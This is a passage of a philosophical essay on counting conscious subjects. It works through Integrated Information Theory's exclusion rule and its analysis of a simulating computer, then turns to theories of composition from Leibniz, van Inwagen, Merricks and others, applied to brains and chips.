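Some partitions cut far more connections than others, so to compare them fairly, the investigator divides each loss by the greatest loss that the same partition could cause in any system of that size. Without this correction, the connections to a single unit would often look like the weakest point just because there are few of them, and the investigator could miss two large halves joined by relatively few connections. The investigator uses the correction only to choose the partition, and φs is the uncorrected loss from that partition.

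In the copying pair, noise in one direction removes 1 ibit out of a possible 1, and noise in both directions removes 2 out of a possible 2. These partitions tie because each removes the maximum possible, and the rule for ties is to use the larger loss, so φs is 2. Neither switch has any φs alone, because when the other switch is held fixed, its next state is the same whether it is on or off now.

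Now suppose that A stops copying B, while B goes on copying A. Replacing B's influence on A with noise then makes no difference, because B has no influence on A, so φs is 0. More generally, a system scores zero if some of its units only send signals to the rest or only receive signals from them. According to IIT, a network whose signals run only forwards, from input to output, therefore can't be a subject, however sophisticated its output.

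### Exclusion

Albantakis and colleagues apply the procedure to a network of three units, A, B and C, with A off and the other two on. Each unit responds to a weighted sum of its incoming signals, with some randomness. In their preprint, A alone has a φs of 0.06, A and B together have 0.17, and all three have 0.13. The pair has a higher φs than every set that overlaps it, so it is a *complex*, IIT's term for a set of units that is a subject. Neither A alone nor the full network is a subject, although the full network's φs is only 0.04 lower than the pair's.

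These results depend on the rule of exclusion, which we can illustrate with invented scores for a network of five units. We assume that any set not listed scores zero.

| Set of units | φs (invented) | Subject? |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 0.4 | no, because it overlaps {1, 2, 3} |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.9 | yes |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 0.2 | no, because it overlaps {1, 2, 3} |
| {4, 5} | 0.3 | yes |

The investigator starts with the highest-scoring set, {1, 2, 3}, which is a subject, and sets its three units aside. Among the remaining units, {4, 5} scores highest, so it is a subject too. The pair {1, 2} scores higher than {4, 5} but is not a subject, because it lies inside a set that scores higher still. If the score of {1, 2, 3} dropped to 0.35, {1, 2} would become a subject with no change in its own score. Some critics object that a thing's consciousness shouldn't depend on facts outside it.

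The investigator chooses complexes one after another, so a set that overlaps an earlier complex cannot rule out a later one. Even if {3, 4} scored 0.5, more than {4, 5}, it could not prevent {4, 5} from being a subject, because unit 3 already belongs to the first complex. If {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} tied at 0.9, the investigator would have to pass over both and take the next best set that had no equal. A tiny difference between their scores would be enough to make one of them a subject.

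The search must also cover different ways of dividing the same matter into units and time into steps. The units of a brain might be molecules, neurons or groups of neurons, and a step might last a millisecond or a minute. IIT uses whichever division gives the complex the highest φs. A group of small parts can count as one unit only if it is more integrated than any set of parts inside it. It need not be more integrated than the larger sets around it, because the units of a complex are not subjects in their own right.

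Albantakis and colleagues support exclusion with an example from introspection. A person who wakes up sees the whole scene in front of her, not just its left side, and she doesn't also see the wall behind her head. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, call exclusion a reasonable assumption but say that, unlike the other axioms, it isn't obvious from introspection. This seems right. Although the person can tell that her experience includes both sides of the scene, she can't tell whether some part of her brain also experiences the left side alone, because that experience would not be hers.

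Albantakis and colleagues need another principle to decide which set is a subject: among overlapping candidates, "what exists is what exists the most". Someone could reject this principle, keep φs as a measure of integration, and say that every set with a positive score is a subject, which would allow overlapping subjects again. The ban on overlapping subjects therefore depends on exclusion and not on the mathematics of φs.

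### The amount of consciousness

Once an investigator has found a complex, a second number, Φ, measures how conscious it is. To calculate Φ, the investigator finds the causes and effects that each subset of the complex's units specifies within the complex. A subset contributes a *distinction* if it specifies them irreducibly and in agreement with the state that the complex as a whole specifies. Distinctions whose causes or effects overlap contribute *relations*. Φ is the sum of the integrated information of all these distinctions and relations. IIT identifies the resulting structure with the experience, so differences in structure are differences in what the experience is like.

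Networks of the same size can have very different values of Φ. Albantakis and colleagues describe a ring of six units in which each unit copies the one before it. The ring is a single complex with a φs of 1.74, but its Φ is only 7.65, because only single units contribute distinctions. Another six-unit network, with varied, overlapping connections, is also a single complex, but it has 24 distinctions and more than 600,000 relations, and its Φ is 6,747.

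A third network, made up of three strongly connected pairs with weak links between them, divides into three complexes. Albantakis and colleagues compare it with the cerebellum, which has several times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex but doesn't seem to contribute to consciousness. They attribute this lack of contribution to the cerebellum's division into modules. The explanation fits the anatomy, although nobody has calculated φs for either structure.

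Units can contribute to Φ without being active, because the table of probabilities covers what they would do in other states. In one five-unit network, turning a unit off raised Φ slightly from 10.79, whereas permanently disabling it reduced Φ to 3.31. For the same reason, a large grid of inactive logic gates can have a high Φ.

### Conscious regions and unconscious wholes

Albantakis and colleagues expect the brain's main complex to lie mostly in the back of the cortex. If they are right, that region is a subject while the woman reads her book, and no neuron or atom in it has any experience of its own. Nothing larger that contains the region is a subject either, so strictly speaking, neither her whole brain nor her whole body is one.

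The rest of her brain may divide into many smaller complexes. These don't overlap the main complex, so exclusion allows them to be subjects too. Her cerebellum might contain many tiny subjects, none of which would be part of the subject who sees the book.

*How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body* describes a further consequence of the theory's assumptions. A system that isn't a complex exists, at best, only from the perspective of some other conscious entity, and so does not "truly exist". That is a strong conclusion to draw from a comparison of scores. If the three-unit network in the preprint had scored slightly higher, it would have existed for itself instead of the pair inside it.

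Exclusion makes IIT resemble Seager and Mørch's view that small subjects fuse into a larger one. Unlike the fusion view, IIT provides a rule for when this happens, which Wilber could not give for sodium and chlorine. But IIT's formula doesn't explain why a complex has experience. Even if we used it to show that a grain of salt had become a complex, we would have to accept IIT's identity between complexes and experiences to conclude that a new subject had appeared.

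A whole that is not a subject may still have subjects among its parts. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, deny that heaps of sand and groups of people are conscious. Two friends who talk to each other form one causal system, but the links within each friend's cortex are presumably far stronger than those between them. Each friend would then contain a complex, but the pair would not be one. A defender of IIT can use this to answer Barnett's argument about pairs of people. Comparing φs also settles a question that maximality left open, namely whether the pair or something in each friend is conscious.

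### Space filled with small subjects

Barrett and colleagues consider what the theory implies for any patch of matter, not just for networks of switches. They conclude that subjects fill all of space and time without gaps or overlaps, so every piece of matter belongs to exactly one subject at any moment. The borders between subjects shift as matter moves and interacts.

Most of these subjects would be tiny and have hardly any content. Barrett and colleagues call them "ontological dust", a phrase they take from Tononi and his colleagues. A subject with rich experience appears only where matter is arranged in a very complex way. Barrett and colleagues suggest that anyone uncomfortable with calling the dust conscious could call it "proto-conscious" and reserve "conscious" for richer cases.

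The tiling picture is an unusual form of panpsychism. Unlike on Wilber's picture, an atom that is a subject would stop being one when a larger complex absorbed it. A table would contain many tiny subjects but, contrary to Roelofs's view, would not be a subject itself. Whether a silicon atom in the sand is a subject would depend on whether it formed a larger complex with its neighbours.

The claim that there are no gaps also needs qualifying, because whatever is left over after the larger complexes have been found is a subject only if it has some power over itself. Neither switch in the copying pair has any, so if the link between A and B broke in both directions, there might be no subject there, at least at the level of the switches. To tell whether this happens elsewhere, we would need to know what nature's smallest units are. IIT's formulas require separate units that change in separate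 steps, but the best-confirmed theories in physics describe continuous fields. Barrett and colleagues think IIT needs to be reformulated in terms of fields.

They don't regard the tiling as an objection to IIT, since most accounts of consciousness have implausible consequences. This is a fair defence against people who reject the theory only because it sounds strange. But we have no independent evidence that dust has experiences, so any reason to believe it does has to come from confidence in the formula.

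### A computer that simulates four units

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) used IIT to compare a small network of on-off units with a basic stored-program computer that simulated it exactly. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results.

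The target network has four units, P, Q, R and S, which form a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer that simulates it has 117 units. Its data registers hold the simulated state of the four units, and its program contains the target's transition table. A multiplexer, which is a circuit that selects among signals, combines the state with the table to work out the next state. A buffer holds this next state until a clock lets the registers update. The computer needs eight updates to simulate one step of the target, but it goes through the same sequence of states as the target for as long as both run.

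The target and the computer are therefore functionally equivalent, but their causal structures are very different. The whole computer has a φs of 0 and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ greater than 6.

Marshall and colleagues attribute this partly to bottlenecks, places where influences between parts must pass through a few central components. A computer's clock also usually drives the other circuits without receiving signals from them, and a single one-way link of this kind is enough to give the whole system a φs of 0. Marshall and colleagues considered larger units too, such as logic gates or registers treated as single components, and report that these don't reproduce the target's structure either.

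They then replaced the target with another network of four units, which follows Rule 110, a simple rule for updating cells according to the states of their neighbours. The new target has a very different causal structure from the first, and the computer simulates it just as accurately. But the computer's own complexes remain small and simple, so changing what it simulates makes little difference to the kind of causal structure it has.

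Marshall and colleagues argue that this computer would still break up into small complexes however large engineers made it and whatever system it simulated. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brains, without having our experience. If IIT is true, we therefore can't judge whether a machine is conscious by how intelligent it is.

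According to IIT, the computer still contains some experience, because each of the 24 complexes is a subject, though presumably a very simple one. Tononi and Koch wrote that digital computers would experience "next to nothing". This may be true of the complexes, but it is misleading about the computer as a whole, which is not a subject. The computer would be an unconscious whole with conscious parts. These parts would be small pieces of circuit, and we would have no reason to expect them to correspond to a program or anything else a user would recognise.

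The result also depends on the design of the machine. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether neuromorphic chips, which imitate the parallel organisation of nervous systems, could form large complexes. They plan to analyse a model of one, but expect this to be harder because it lacks the bottlenecks that allow shortcuts in the calculation for an ordinary computer.

### Computation and wiring

A computational functionalist holds that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. On this view, experience depends on what a system computes and not on how its parts connect, so the computer has whatever experience the four-unit network has. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*, it appears possible to build conventional systems with features that some theories of consciousness emphasise, such as mechanisms that select information for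 wider distribution. The functionalist can therefore treat the result of Findlay and colleagues as evidence against IIT rather than as evidence about computers.

The dispute is clearest in a simpler example from Albantakis and colleagues, which compares three electronic tollbooths that each open their gate after eight coins. Each booth has three on-off units and passes through eight states in the same overall order, but the units are connected differently in each booth. The first has a Φ of 21.01 and the second a Φ of 3.64. The third has a φs of 0 and breaks up into two complexes.

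A functionalist will ask what makes the first tollbooth's experience so much richer than the second's, given that the difference doesn't affect the counting. A defender of IIT can reply that experience need not be useful, since dreamers have vivid experiences while doing almost nothing. But a dreaming brain still computes a great deal, so dreams don't help us choose between the two views.

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan criticises the view that conventional computers could never be conscious. He uses variations on a thought experiment in which artificial parts gradually replace a woman's neurons. Each new part responds exactly as the old neuron did, so she goes on describing her red book in the same words. If she ends up with no experience, her experience must have faded or vanished without her ever reporting a change.

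How serious a problem this is for IIT depends on the new parts. If each artificial neuron takes the old one's place in the network, the large complex might be preserved, and IIT would not imply that her experience disappears. If surgeons instead connect her body to one conventional computer that simulates all her neurons, IIT does imply that her experience disappears. Her reports would remain the same, but a defender of IIT can say that they are no longer reports of an experience. Shanahan thinks that both functionalism and IIT can contribute to a science of consciousness, and he does not champion the first or reject the second outright.

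Functionalists can also require more than the right outputs. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes that a machine must reproduce the relevant internal organisation of a conscious system, including how its states respond to interventions. This organisation must belong to the machine itself, not just to an observer's way of labelling its states. In a toy model, this requirement distinguishes systems with feedback loops from lookup tables, which store an answer for every input. Whether a stored-program computer meets it depends on how its hardware and software are organised.

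This is a better reply than an appeal to behaviour alone. It also brings functionalism closer to IIT, because the machine's internal causes now matter in both theories. The two still differ over the organisation of a running program, which might be enough on the functionalist view. In IIT, the program counts only if the physical machine has units that form a suitable complex.

Another objection, which critics call the unfolding argument, concerns evidence. Albantakis and colleagues accept that for any network with feedback and separate, countable states, a network with only forward connections can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. According to IIT, the network with feedback might be conscious, but the other would not be. Critics infer that no test of behaviour could ever show that IIT is right about this difference. The objection is especially awkward for verdicts about machines,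 because researchers who study healthy people can at least begin with a system that they already believe to be conscious.

### What nobody has calculated

Even someone who accepts IIT cannot yet use it to work out which parts of a real chip are subjects. Barrett and colleagues argue that φs isn't well defined for real physical systems in general, and that researchers have calculated it only for toy models.

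One problem is that the formula requires the probability of the next state given the present state alone, but real systems have memory beyond their present state. For example, suppose a lamp flashes on one step in every three. If an investigator records only whether it is on or off, the chance that an unlit lamp will flash next depends on how long it has been off, so the present state doesn't give a single probability to enter in the table.

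The investigator could solve this by including the lamp's internal timer in the description. But IIT requires comparing *all* the ways of dividing a system into units and states, and some of them leave out the timer. If φs is undefined for one of these descriptions, the investigator can't find the highest value across all of them.

Brains have this kind of memory under the descriptions scientists typically use. Barrett and colleagues discuss a possible repair, treating all past histories as equally likely, but for some systems the answer doesn't converge as the histories get longer. A defender could instead limit the search to descriptions without memory, but this would change the theory and might rule out the descriptions of the brain that its defenders want to use.

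The formula is also difficult to apply to continuous quantities. It treats every state of a unit as equally likely at the start, which makes sense for a switch with two positions. But a voltage can take any value in a range, and probability cannot be spread evenly over a range that lacks precise limits. An investigator could divide the voltage into bands, but it is uncertain whether φs would stay bounded as the bands became narrower.

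The size of the search is also a problem. A system of 117 units has about 1.7 × 10³⁵ subsets, not counting the possible partitions, larger units or lengths of time. Findlay and colleagues could analyse their computer because its bottlenecks allowed shortcuts. They also treated its units as indivisible switches that change in regular steps. A transistor in a desktop computer has a continuously varying voltage and is made of many atoms, which IIT would also require us to consider as possible units.

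Defenders of IIT often cite experiments on people. In the best-known ones, researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and record the brain's electrical response. They then calculate the *perturbational complexity index* (PCI), which measures how varied the response is. PCI is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than when people are awake, and doctors can use it to assess patients with brain injuries. Marshall and colleagues see this as an important success for IIT, because the theory predicted that consciousness requires a brain to be both integrated and capable of many different states.

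Barrett and colleagues agree that the results are encouraging, but describe PCI as a proxy for Φ rather than an approximation. An approximation has some limit on its error. For example, physicists can calculate a rocket's path with Newton's theory and know how far the result could differ from that of Einstein's. PCI has no such limit, because Φ has no defined value in a brain to compare it with. Barrett and colleagues compare such measures to gross domestic product, which people use as a rough guide to living standards although no formula connects the two. Other proxies for Φ often disagree with one another even in simple models.

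The PCI results may also fit theories on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. They don't test exclusion either. A varied and widespread response suggests that the cortex is integrated, but someone who believes its parts are also subjects would expect it too.

So the conclusion about a real chip is much less certain than the one about the 117-unit computer. If IIT is true and logic gates are the right units, one-way links and bottlenecks are a good reason to think that a conventional processor isn't a subject as a whole. But under IIT we can't just assume that logic gates are the right units. We would have to compare them with atoms, transistors and every other possible unit, and the present formula doesn't always give an answer. For now, nobody can use it to show how many subjects a chip contains or where they are.

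## Whether a machine is one thing or many

Counting the subjects in a chip requires a view of which things the chip contains. IIT provides one, on which only complexes are fully real. Other philosophers rely on older ideas about what makes something one thing. Earlier philosophers applied these ideas to machines long before there were computers.

### Leibniz on watches and animals

Leibniz thought that a watch and an animal are both machines, but that only the animal is truly one thing. According to Rateau's *L'invention des "machines de la nature"* (2022), Leibniz seems to have first defined "machines of nature" in an April 1692 letter to Bishop Bossuet, as "machines everywhere, no matter how small their parts". An animal has organs, the organs have smaller organs inside them, and so on without end. Nachtomy's *Leibniz on Artificial and Natural Machines* (2011) stresses that such a machine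 remains a machine in the least of its parts. The smallest parts of a watch are not machines, and Leibniz remarked in the *Monadology* that a fragment from the tooth of a brass wheel shows no sign of what the wheel was for.

Leibniz called artificial machines beings by aggregation, like a flock or an army. He wrote to the theologian Antoine Arnauld in 1686 that calling two diamonds in different countries "the pair" doesn't make them one substance, and that they wouldn't become one even if they touched. In his view, the unity of a flock, an army or a watch likewise comes from the minds of those who think of it as one.

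The desktop computer fails Leibniz's test because the silicon of a transistor contains no smaller circuits. The woman with the red book seems to fail it too. Her cells contain molecules that work as pumps and motors, but a carbon atom in one of these molecules has no organs. If a machine of nature must have organs within organs without end, biologists have not found one.

But Leibniz's distinction may not depend on complexity. Raymont (1998) argues in *Leibniz's Distinction Between Natural and Artificial Machines* that a natural machine is a true unity because it has a "substantial form", whereas an artificial machine is a mere aggregate of substances. Nachtomy similarly says that a soul or form makes a natural machine one and the same thing down to its least parts. He adds that the distinction coincides with the one between living and non-living things.

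On this reading, the woman is one thing because she has a soul, and studying how she is organised could not independently establish her unity. Leibniz would say that the computer has no soul of its own but consists of substances that perceive. He gives no way to check this by examining the computer, and anyone who thinks it may have a soul will also doubt that it is an aggregate.

### Van Inwagen's question

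Many contemporary philosophers ask what makes a thing one without mentioning souls. In *When Are Objects Parts?* (1987) and his book *Material Beings* (1990), van Inwagen asks when some things make up one thing. He calls this the *special composition question*. Some things compose a whole if they are all parts of it, no two of them overlap, and every part of the whole overlaps at least one of them. The bricks of a house compose it, and so do its north and south halves.

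Van Inwagen puts the question in practical terms by asking what you would have to do to some separate objects to make them compose something. For the desktop computer, we can imagine its components laid out on a bench and ask what a technician must do to them before there is one more object in the room.

One answer is that components form a whole if and only if they touch. Van Inwagen replies that two people don't create a new object by shaking hands. He admits that he can't prove this, because he knows of nothing more plausible to derive it from. McQueen and Tsuchiya (2023) also point out, in *When do parts form wholes?*, that if contact were necessary there would be no water molecules, because their oxygen and hydrogen atoms are about 96 picometres apart.

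Van Inwagen thinks fastening things together doesn't always create a new thing. If two people became paralysed in the middle of a handshake and couldn't let go, they would be fastened together, but he thinks there would still be only the two of them. If he is right, a technician who assembles a computer with screws and solder needn't create anything.

Drawing on physics, McKenzie and Muller (2016) propose in *Bound States and the Special Composition Question* that things compose something when and only when they are in a bound state, which roughly means that they stay together unless something supplies the energy to separate them. Silicon atoms and crystals qualify, and whole chips and living bodies probably do too. But so do the earth and the moon, which are bound by gravity. The proposal treats machines and organisms alike, and it gives no reason to connect being bound with having experiences.

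### If nothing ever composes anything

The simplest answer to van Inwagen's question is "never", a view philosophers call mereological nihilism. On this view, only simples, or things without parts, exist. If electrons and quarks are simples, they exist, but there are no silicon atoms, chips, neurons or women.

Brenner argues in *Mereological Nihilism and Personal Ontology* that this view is economical, since the nihilist needs fewer things, fewer kinds of thing and no laws connecting the properties of wholes with those of their parts. Brenner also raises a puzzle about mass. If a table made of 10 kilograms of particles is a further object that also weighs 10 kilograms, why don't the particles and the table weigh 20 kilograms together? Brenner rejects the reply that the sum counts the same mass twice, because the table is distinct from its particles. But the table also overlaps with its particles,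 so their total mass need not be the sum of the two, just as with Roelofs's woman and her brain.

Van Inwagen's objection to nihilism is that you and I exist and have parts. Brenner reports that Sider and other nihilists reply, more or less, that we don't exist, and that the particles we take to compose us collectively have our experiences. Brenner finds this unsatisfying and suggests that a nihilist could instead say that each person is a simple, such as an immaterial soul. He argues that every popular objection to souls has a counterpart that works against composite objects, so people who dismiss souls for those reasons should be less confident that they have parts.

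If things never compose a whole, there is no composite subject in the body or in the computer. A panpsychist could still say that each particle is a subject. If the particles in the woman's head can jointly have an experience, perhaps the particles in a chip can too. A nihilist who accepts joint experience still has to ask whether the computer's particles have any, even though no single thing there would have it.

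### If any things compose something

The opposite answer is "always", meaning that any separate things, however scattered, compose a further thing. A world with two simples would then contain three objects. A world with *n* simples would contain 2ⁿ − 1, because each simple can be in or out of a collection, and the empty collection doesn't count. Ten simples would give 1,023 objects, 1,013 of them composite.

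This answer is popular largely because of an argument from vagueness, which David Lewis gave in 1986 and Sider developed in 2001.

1. Suppose composition happens in some cases but not in others. Then a series of tiny changes could lead from a case where it doesn't happen to a case where it does.
2. The series must contain either a sharp cut-off or some borderline cases.
3. A sharp cut-off would be arbitrary. It is hard to believe that the computer came into existence at one particular hundredth of a turn of a screw.
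4. There can't be borderline cases either.
5. Therefore, composition happens always or never.

*Composition and Vagueness* quotes Sider's reason for the fourth step. If it were unsettled whether the components had composed a computer, it would be unsettled how many objects there were in the world. But we can state that there are exactly *n* objects using only logical words such as "not", "there is" and "the same as", and Sider thinks these words aren't vague.

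The argument is compatible with both "always" and "never", so a supporter of "always" has to add that at least one composite thing exists. Its steps can also be disputed. IIT's comparison of φs would provide a sharp cut-off that isn't obviously arbitrary, and van Inwagen accepts that it can be vague whether some things compose anything. Sider has used similar reasoning to argue that objects have parts in time as well as in space. This would add candidates, such as the part of the woman that exists only from breakfast to noon. Noonan (2025) argues in *A Flaw in Sider's Vagueness Argument for Perdurantism* that this extension fails.

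Van Inwagen argues against "always", and the notes *More van Inwagen* (2001) set out his argument step by step. Suppose the woman's body has replaced all its atoms in the last ten years. Her old atoms still exist, so if composition always happens, they compose something now. Van Inwagen argues that this must be the same thing they composed ten years ago, since any other view of how long scattered objects last would be arbitrary or would make their existence depend on the exact position of every part. Ten years ago they composed the woman, so they would have to compose her now, which they clearly don't.

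The weak point is the assumption that the same atoms compose only one thing at a time. A supporter of "always" can say that the atoms once composed both the woman and a mass of matter, and that only the mass still exists. The figure of 1,023 would then be a minimum. The chip and the piece of silicon it is made of might also be two objects in exactly the same place, with different histories.

On this answer, the computer's parts make up or belong to a vast number of candidate subjects, including the chip, half the chip, and the chip together with the woman's left shoe. The woman also contains a vast number of candidates, including brains that differ by one neuron. A candidate need not be a subject, and only someone who also accepts unrestricted combination of minds will conclude that every candidate has experiences.

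### If only living things have parts

In *Material Beings*, van Inwagen answers that some things compose something if and only if their activity constitutes a life or there is only one of them. *More van Inwagen* explains that a life in this sense is a self-maintaining event with reasonably clear limits. It is also "jealous", meaning that the activity of the same things never constitutes two lives at once. The activity of a smaller set of the woman's particles can still constitute the life of a cell.

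The only composite candidates in the body are therefore the woman and her cells. Her brain, her left hemisphere and the back of her cortex aren't candidates, because van Inwagen denies that they exist. The computer contains no composite candidates. On his view even its silicon atoms don't exist, since each would be a nonliving thing made of smaller particles. Van Inwagen thinks people who say that there is a computer on the desk are getting at something true, namely that there are simples "arranged computerwise".

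The answer is neat, but it depends on a definition of life, which is difficult to give. McQueen and Tsuchiya mention the long history of failed attempts to define self-maintenance precisely. Skowronski's *Cryptobiosis and Composition* examines how the answer applies to cryptobiosis, a state in which an organism's activity almost or completely stops. A tardigrade, for example, can dry out and revive when it gets wet. If its molecules are no longer engaged in a life, they compose nothing while it is dry. Either the animal stops existing and comes back, or a life can continue when nothing is happening. Someone who chooses the second option needs to explain why a switched-off machine couldn't continue in the same way.

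### Shining, supporting weight and thinking

Van Inwagen needs a reason to say that particles compose organisms, rather than that they never compose anything. In *Material Beings*, he argues that many small things acting together can do much of what we attribute to a single object. Particles can shine together without composing a lamp, or support a weight together without composing a shelf. But he holds that thinking requires a single thinker, so the woman must exist because she thinks.

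The claim is doubtful if thinking means working something out, because a committee can produce a budget that no member worked out alone. It is more plausible for experience. When a shelf supports some books, each of its particles exerts a small force, and these forces add up to the weight of the books. Nobody can similarly explain how small contributions from each particle add up to the experience of a red book.

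Even if the particles compose an organism, we still don't know how they produce the experience. So the difference between supporting weight and having an experience doesn't show that experience needs a single owner.

Van Inwagen's claim, much like James's about the twelve men, is a denial that thinking can be done jointly, not an argument against joint thinking. A nihilist who says that particles have experiences collectively has already rejected that denial, and the comparison with shelves gives her no reason to change her mind.

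A defender might say that every argument needs a starting premise, and that the woman is more certain of her own existence than of any theory about parts. This is a good reason to take her existence seriously. But if many particles could jointly have an experience, they could presumably also jointly have the thought "I am one thing". As with the conscious neurons of Edwards and Somov, the woman would have the same impression of being a single thinker whether she was one thing or many.

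The claim that thinking requires a single thinker also gives no special support to van Inwagen's view that parts make up a single thing only when they form a living thing. If a computer isn't a single thing, the claim implies that it can't think. But someone convinced that a computer had experiences could reason in the other direction, and conclude that it is a single thing and that van Inwagen's view is wrong.

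### Wholes with powers of their own

Merricks argues in *Objects and Persons* that there are no statues, rocks or chairs, because they would cause nothing that their microscopic parts don't already cause. His best-known example is a baseball that breaks a window. The atoms arranged as a baseball are enough to break the window, so the baseball would either do nothing or cause something that already had a sufficient cause. Merricks concludes that there are no baseballs. The same reasoning seems to eliminate the chip, because its transistors already account for everything it does.

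Merricks makes an exception for people because he thinks that, being conscious, they have powers their parts don't duplicate. Suppose a woman loses a finger. According to Merricks, the atoms in the rest of her didn't compose a conscious being before the accident, since there would then have been two conscious beings where there was only one. They do compose one afterwards, although he supposes that neither the atoms nor the relations among them have changed. He infers that consciousness isn't fixed by what atoms are like and how they are arranged, so a conscious being can make a difference that its atoms do not.

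McQueen and Tsuchiya object that Merricks gives no experimental evidence for these extra powers, and that his argument depends on a strong form of mind-body dualism that many philosophers find unpersuasive. A materialist can also hold that the atoms' relations to the lost finger are relevant to whether they compose a conscious being.

On Merricks's view, the candidate in the body is the woman herself. Her cells would qualify only if they too had powers that their parts lacked, and consciousness is the only source of such powers that he relies on. The same goes for the computer, so we would normally have to find out whether it is conscious before we could say that it exists, and we can't use the theory of composition to find that out.

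McQueen and Tsuchiya try to measure a whole's powers with integrated information instead. They use IIT 3.0, which is earlier than the version of the theory with φs. By their rule, some things compose an object if they form a complex or have some irreducible causal role within one. They estimate which systems qualify by looking for feedback. In a lively classroom, the students respond to one another, but there is far more feedback inside each student's brain, so the class isn't an object. A starling in a flock responds to about seven neighbours, while a typical neuron in a mammal's brain may be connected to 1,000 to 10,000 others, so they think the birds exist but the flock probably doesn't. They leave open whether a forest exists, because trees exchange water, nutrients and signals through underground fungi.

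The rule deals well with classrooms, but McQueen and Tsuchiya move too quickly from a student's brain to the student. If the complex lies inside the brain, it doesn't include the student's legs, so a further argument is needed to show that a whole human being exists. The problem is probably worse for the computer, because the machine that Findlay and colleagues analysed was not a complex as a whole. If that result carries over to the version of IIT that McQueen and Tsuchiya use, the computer on the desk doesn't exist, although small pieces of its circuitry do.

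Their rule usefully separates existence from consciousness. A neuron inside the woman's main complex can exist as a part of it, but exclusion prevents the neuron from being conscious. She could then have real parts, none of which is a subject.

### Organisms and artefacts

Several of these answers favour organisms over artefacts, as Kofman did when he classed computers with cooking pots. But philosophers disagree about which ordinary objects to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ordinary Objects* list several philosophers who deny that most ordinary objects exist but make an exception for organisms. Others accept both organisms and artefacts but reject mountains, and one view rejects organisms but accepts brains. In Leibniz's case, too, *Corpus vivens est Automaton sui perpetuativum ex naturae instituto* asks whether any criterion is clear enough to separate the products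 of nature from those of art.

Suppose a laboratory assembled a bacterium molecule by molecule, and the bacterium then fed, grew and divided like any other. If an artefact is anything that people make, this cell is an artefact. But its molecules do everything that a naturally grown cell's molecules do, so on van Inwagen's answer they compose something. Some real cells are already partly artificial. In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute put a synthetic genome into a bacterial cell of a related species, and the cell multiplied. It would be strange if whether such a cell is a single thing depended on how much of it was made in a laboratory.

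Implants raise a different problem for van Inwagen, because it is unclear which of them are parts of the woman. A titanium hip doesn't take part in her metabolism, so he could say it isn't part of her, but the enamel on her teeth takes little part in it either. A pacemaker helps keep her alive, but so does the air in the room, which few people would count as part of her. Wherever he draws the line, it is hard to see why her experience should depend on it.

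It would matter more if surgeons replaced some of her neurons with chips, as in the cases Shanahan discusses. Suppose the chips aren't alive and so aren't parts of her. Her cells and the chips now produce her thoughts together. Van Inwagen could say that only she thinks and that the chips are tools, like a pencil and paper. But the chips do the same work as the neurons they replaced. If the chips can contribute to her thoughts without being parts of her, it is less clear why the neurons had to be parts of her, or why there had to be an organism at all.

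A machine could also maintain itself by finding its own energy, detecting worn components and building replacements, until none of its original material was left. Van Inwagen could deny that this was a life, but he would have to name something it lacked other than a biological ancestor. If he accepted it as a life, the machine would be one thing, and what mattered would be whether a thing maintained itself. An ordinary desktop computer would still not be one thing, because it depends on people to repair it.

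But self-repair does not seem to be what would make a machine conscious. A machine with a few simple reflexes might replace its own parts for centuries, while a far more sophisticated one might depend on a technician. It makes sense to look for self-maintenance when asking how an object lasts while its matter changes, but those who use it to identify subjects still have to explain what it has to do with experience.

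### One thing without being a subject

In a dissertation on the composition of consciousness, Thiel (2017) asks separately when parts make up an object and when they make up a phenomenal consciousness. The distinction is useful because a thing can be a single object without having any experience. An oak is a single organism, and so is a woman under general anaesthetic. The oak presumably never has experiences, and the woman may have none until she wakes up, although she is still alive and her cells still compose her.

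If several things can't have an experience jointly, a subject has to be one thing, and a theory of composition can shorten the list of candidates. Van Inwagen's answer rules out the chip, and nihilism rules out everything with parts. But a shorter list doesn't settle which of the remaining candidates are subjects. Van Inwagen's includes the woman and trillions of her cells, all of which are composite living things. He thinks she is a subject because she thinks, not because she is alive, and his answer to the composition question leaves open whether any of her cells is also a subject.

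## Whether a subject can have subjects among its parts

Roelofs pointed out that the woman with the red book could lose any one of her neurons and still be a subject. The rest of her brain would then be enough for a subject, so it seems to be enough for one now, while that neuron is still in place.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so it contains about 86 billion near-copies of itself that are each missing a different neuron, and about 3.7 × 10²¹ more that are each missing two. A conscious computer would raise the same puzzle if it had transistors it could do without. The puzzle doesn't depend on neurons or atoms having experiences, so it arises for materialists as much as for panpsychists.

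### Unger, Olson and Simon

Peter Unger, in *The Mental Problems of the Many*, introduces the puzzle with clouds. A cloud's droplets thin out gradually at its edge, as one can see from an aeroplane, though from the ground the edge can look sharp. Two collections of these droplets might differ only in that one includes a certain droplet on the far left and the other includes one on the far right instead. They have the same number of droplets and may have the same mass, so if either is a cloud, both are. There are many such pairs of droplets, so the same reasoning yields millions of clouds where there seemed to be one.

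This doesn't trouble Unger much, nor does the thought that he has billions of overlapping digestive systems. Whether we count one digestion or billions seems to be a matter of how we choose to talk. But when he tastes chocolate, he finds it incredible that billions of others in his chair are tasting it too. He finds it even harder to believe in billions of choosers. Suppose he decides to imagine a cat, when he could as easily have imagined a horse or a dog. If all the others were free to choose for themselves, it would be odd if none of them ever picked the horse. A materialist can reply that the agreement is no coincidence, because their choices depend on nearly the same neurons, but that still leaves billions of choosers.

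The philosopher Eric Olson discusses the thinking-parts problem, which concerns parts such as a person's head or upper half that seem to contain everything that matters for thinking. Suppose a woman believes that she is a whole human being. If her head thinks too, it presumably has the same belief on the same evidence, and it is wrong. She would then need some reason to believe that she isn't the head.

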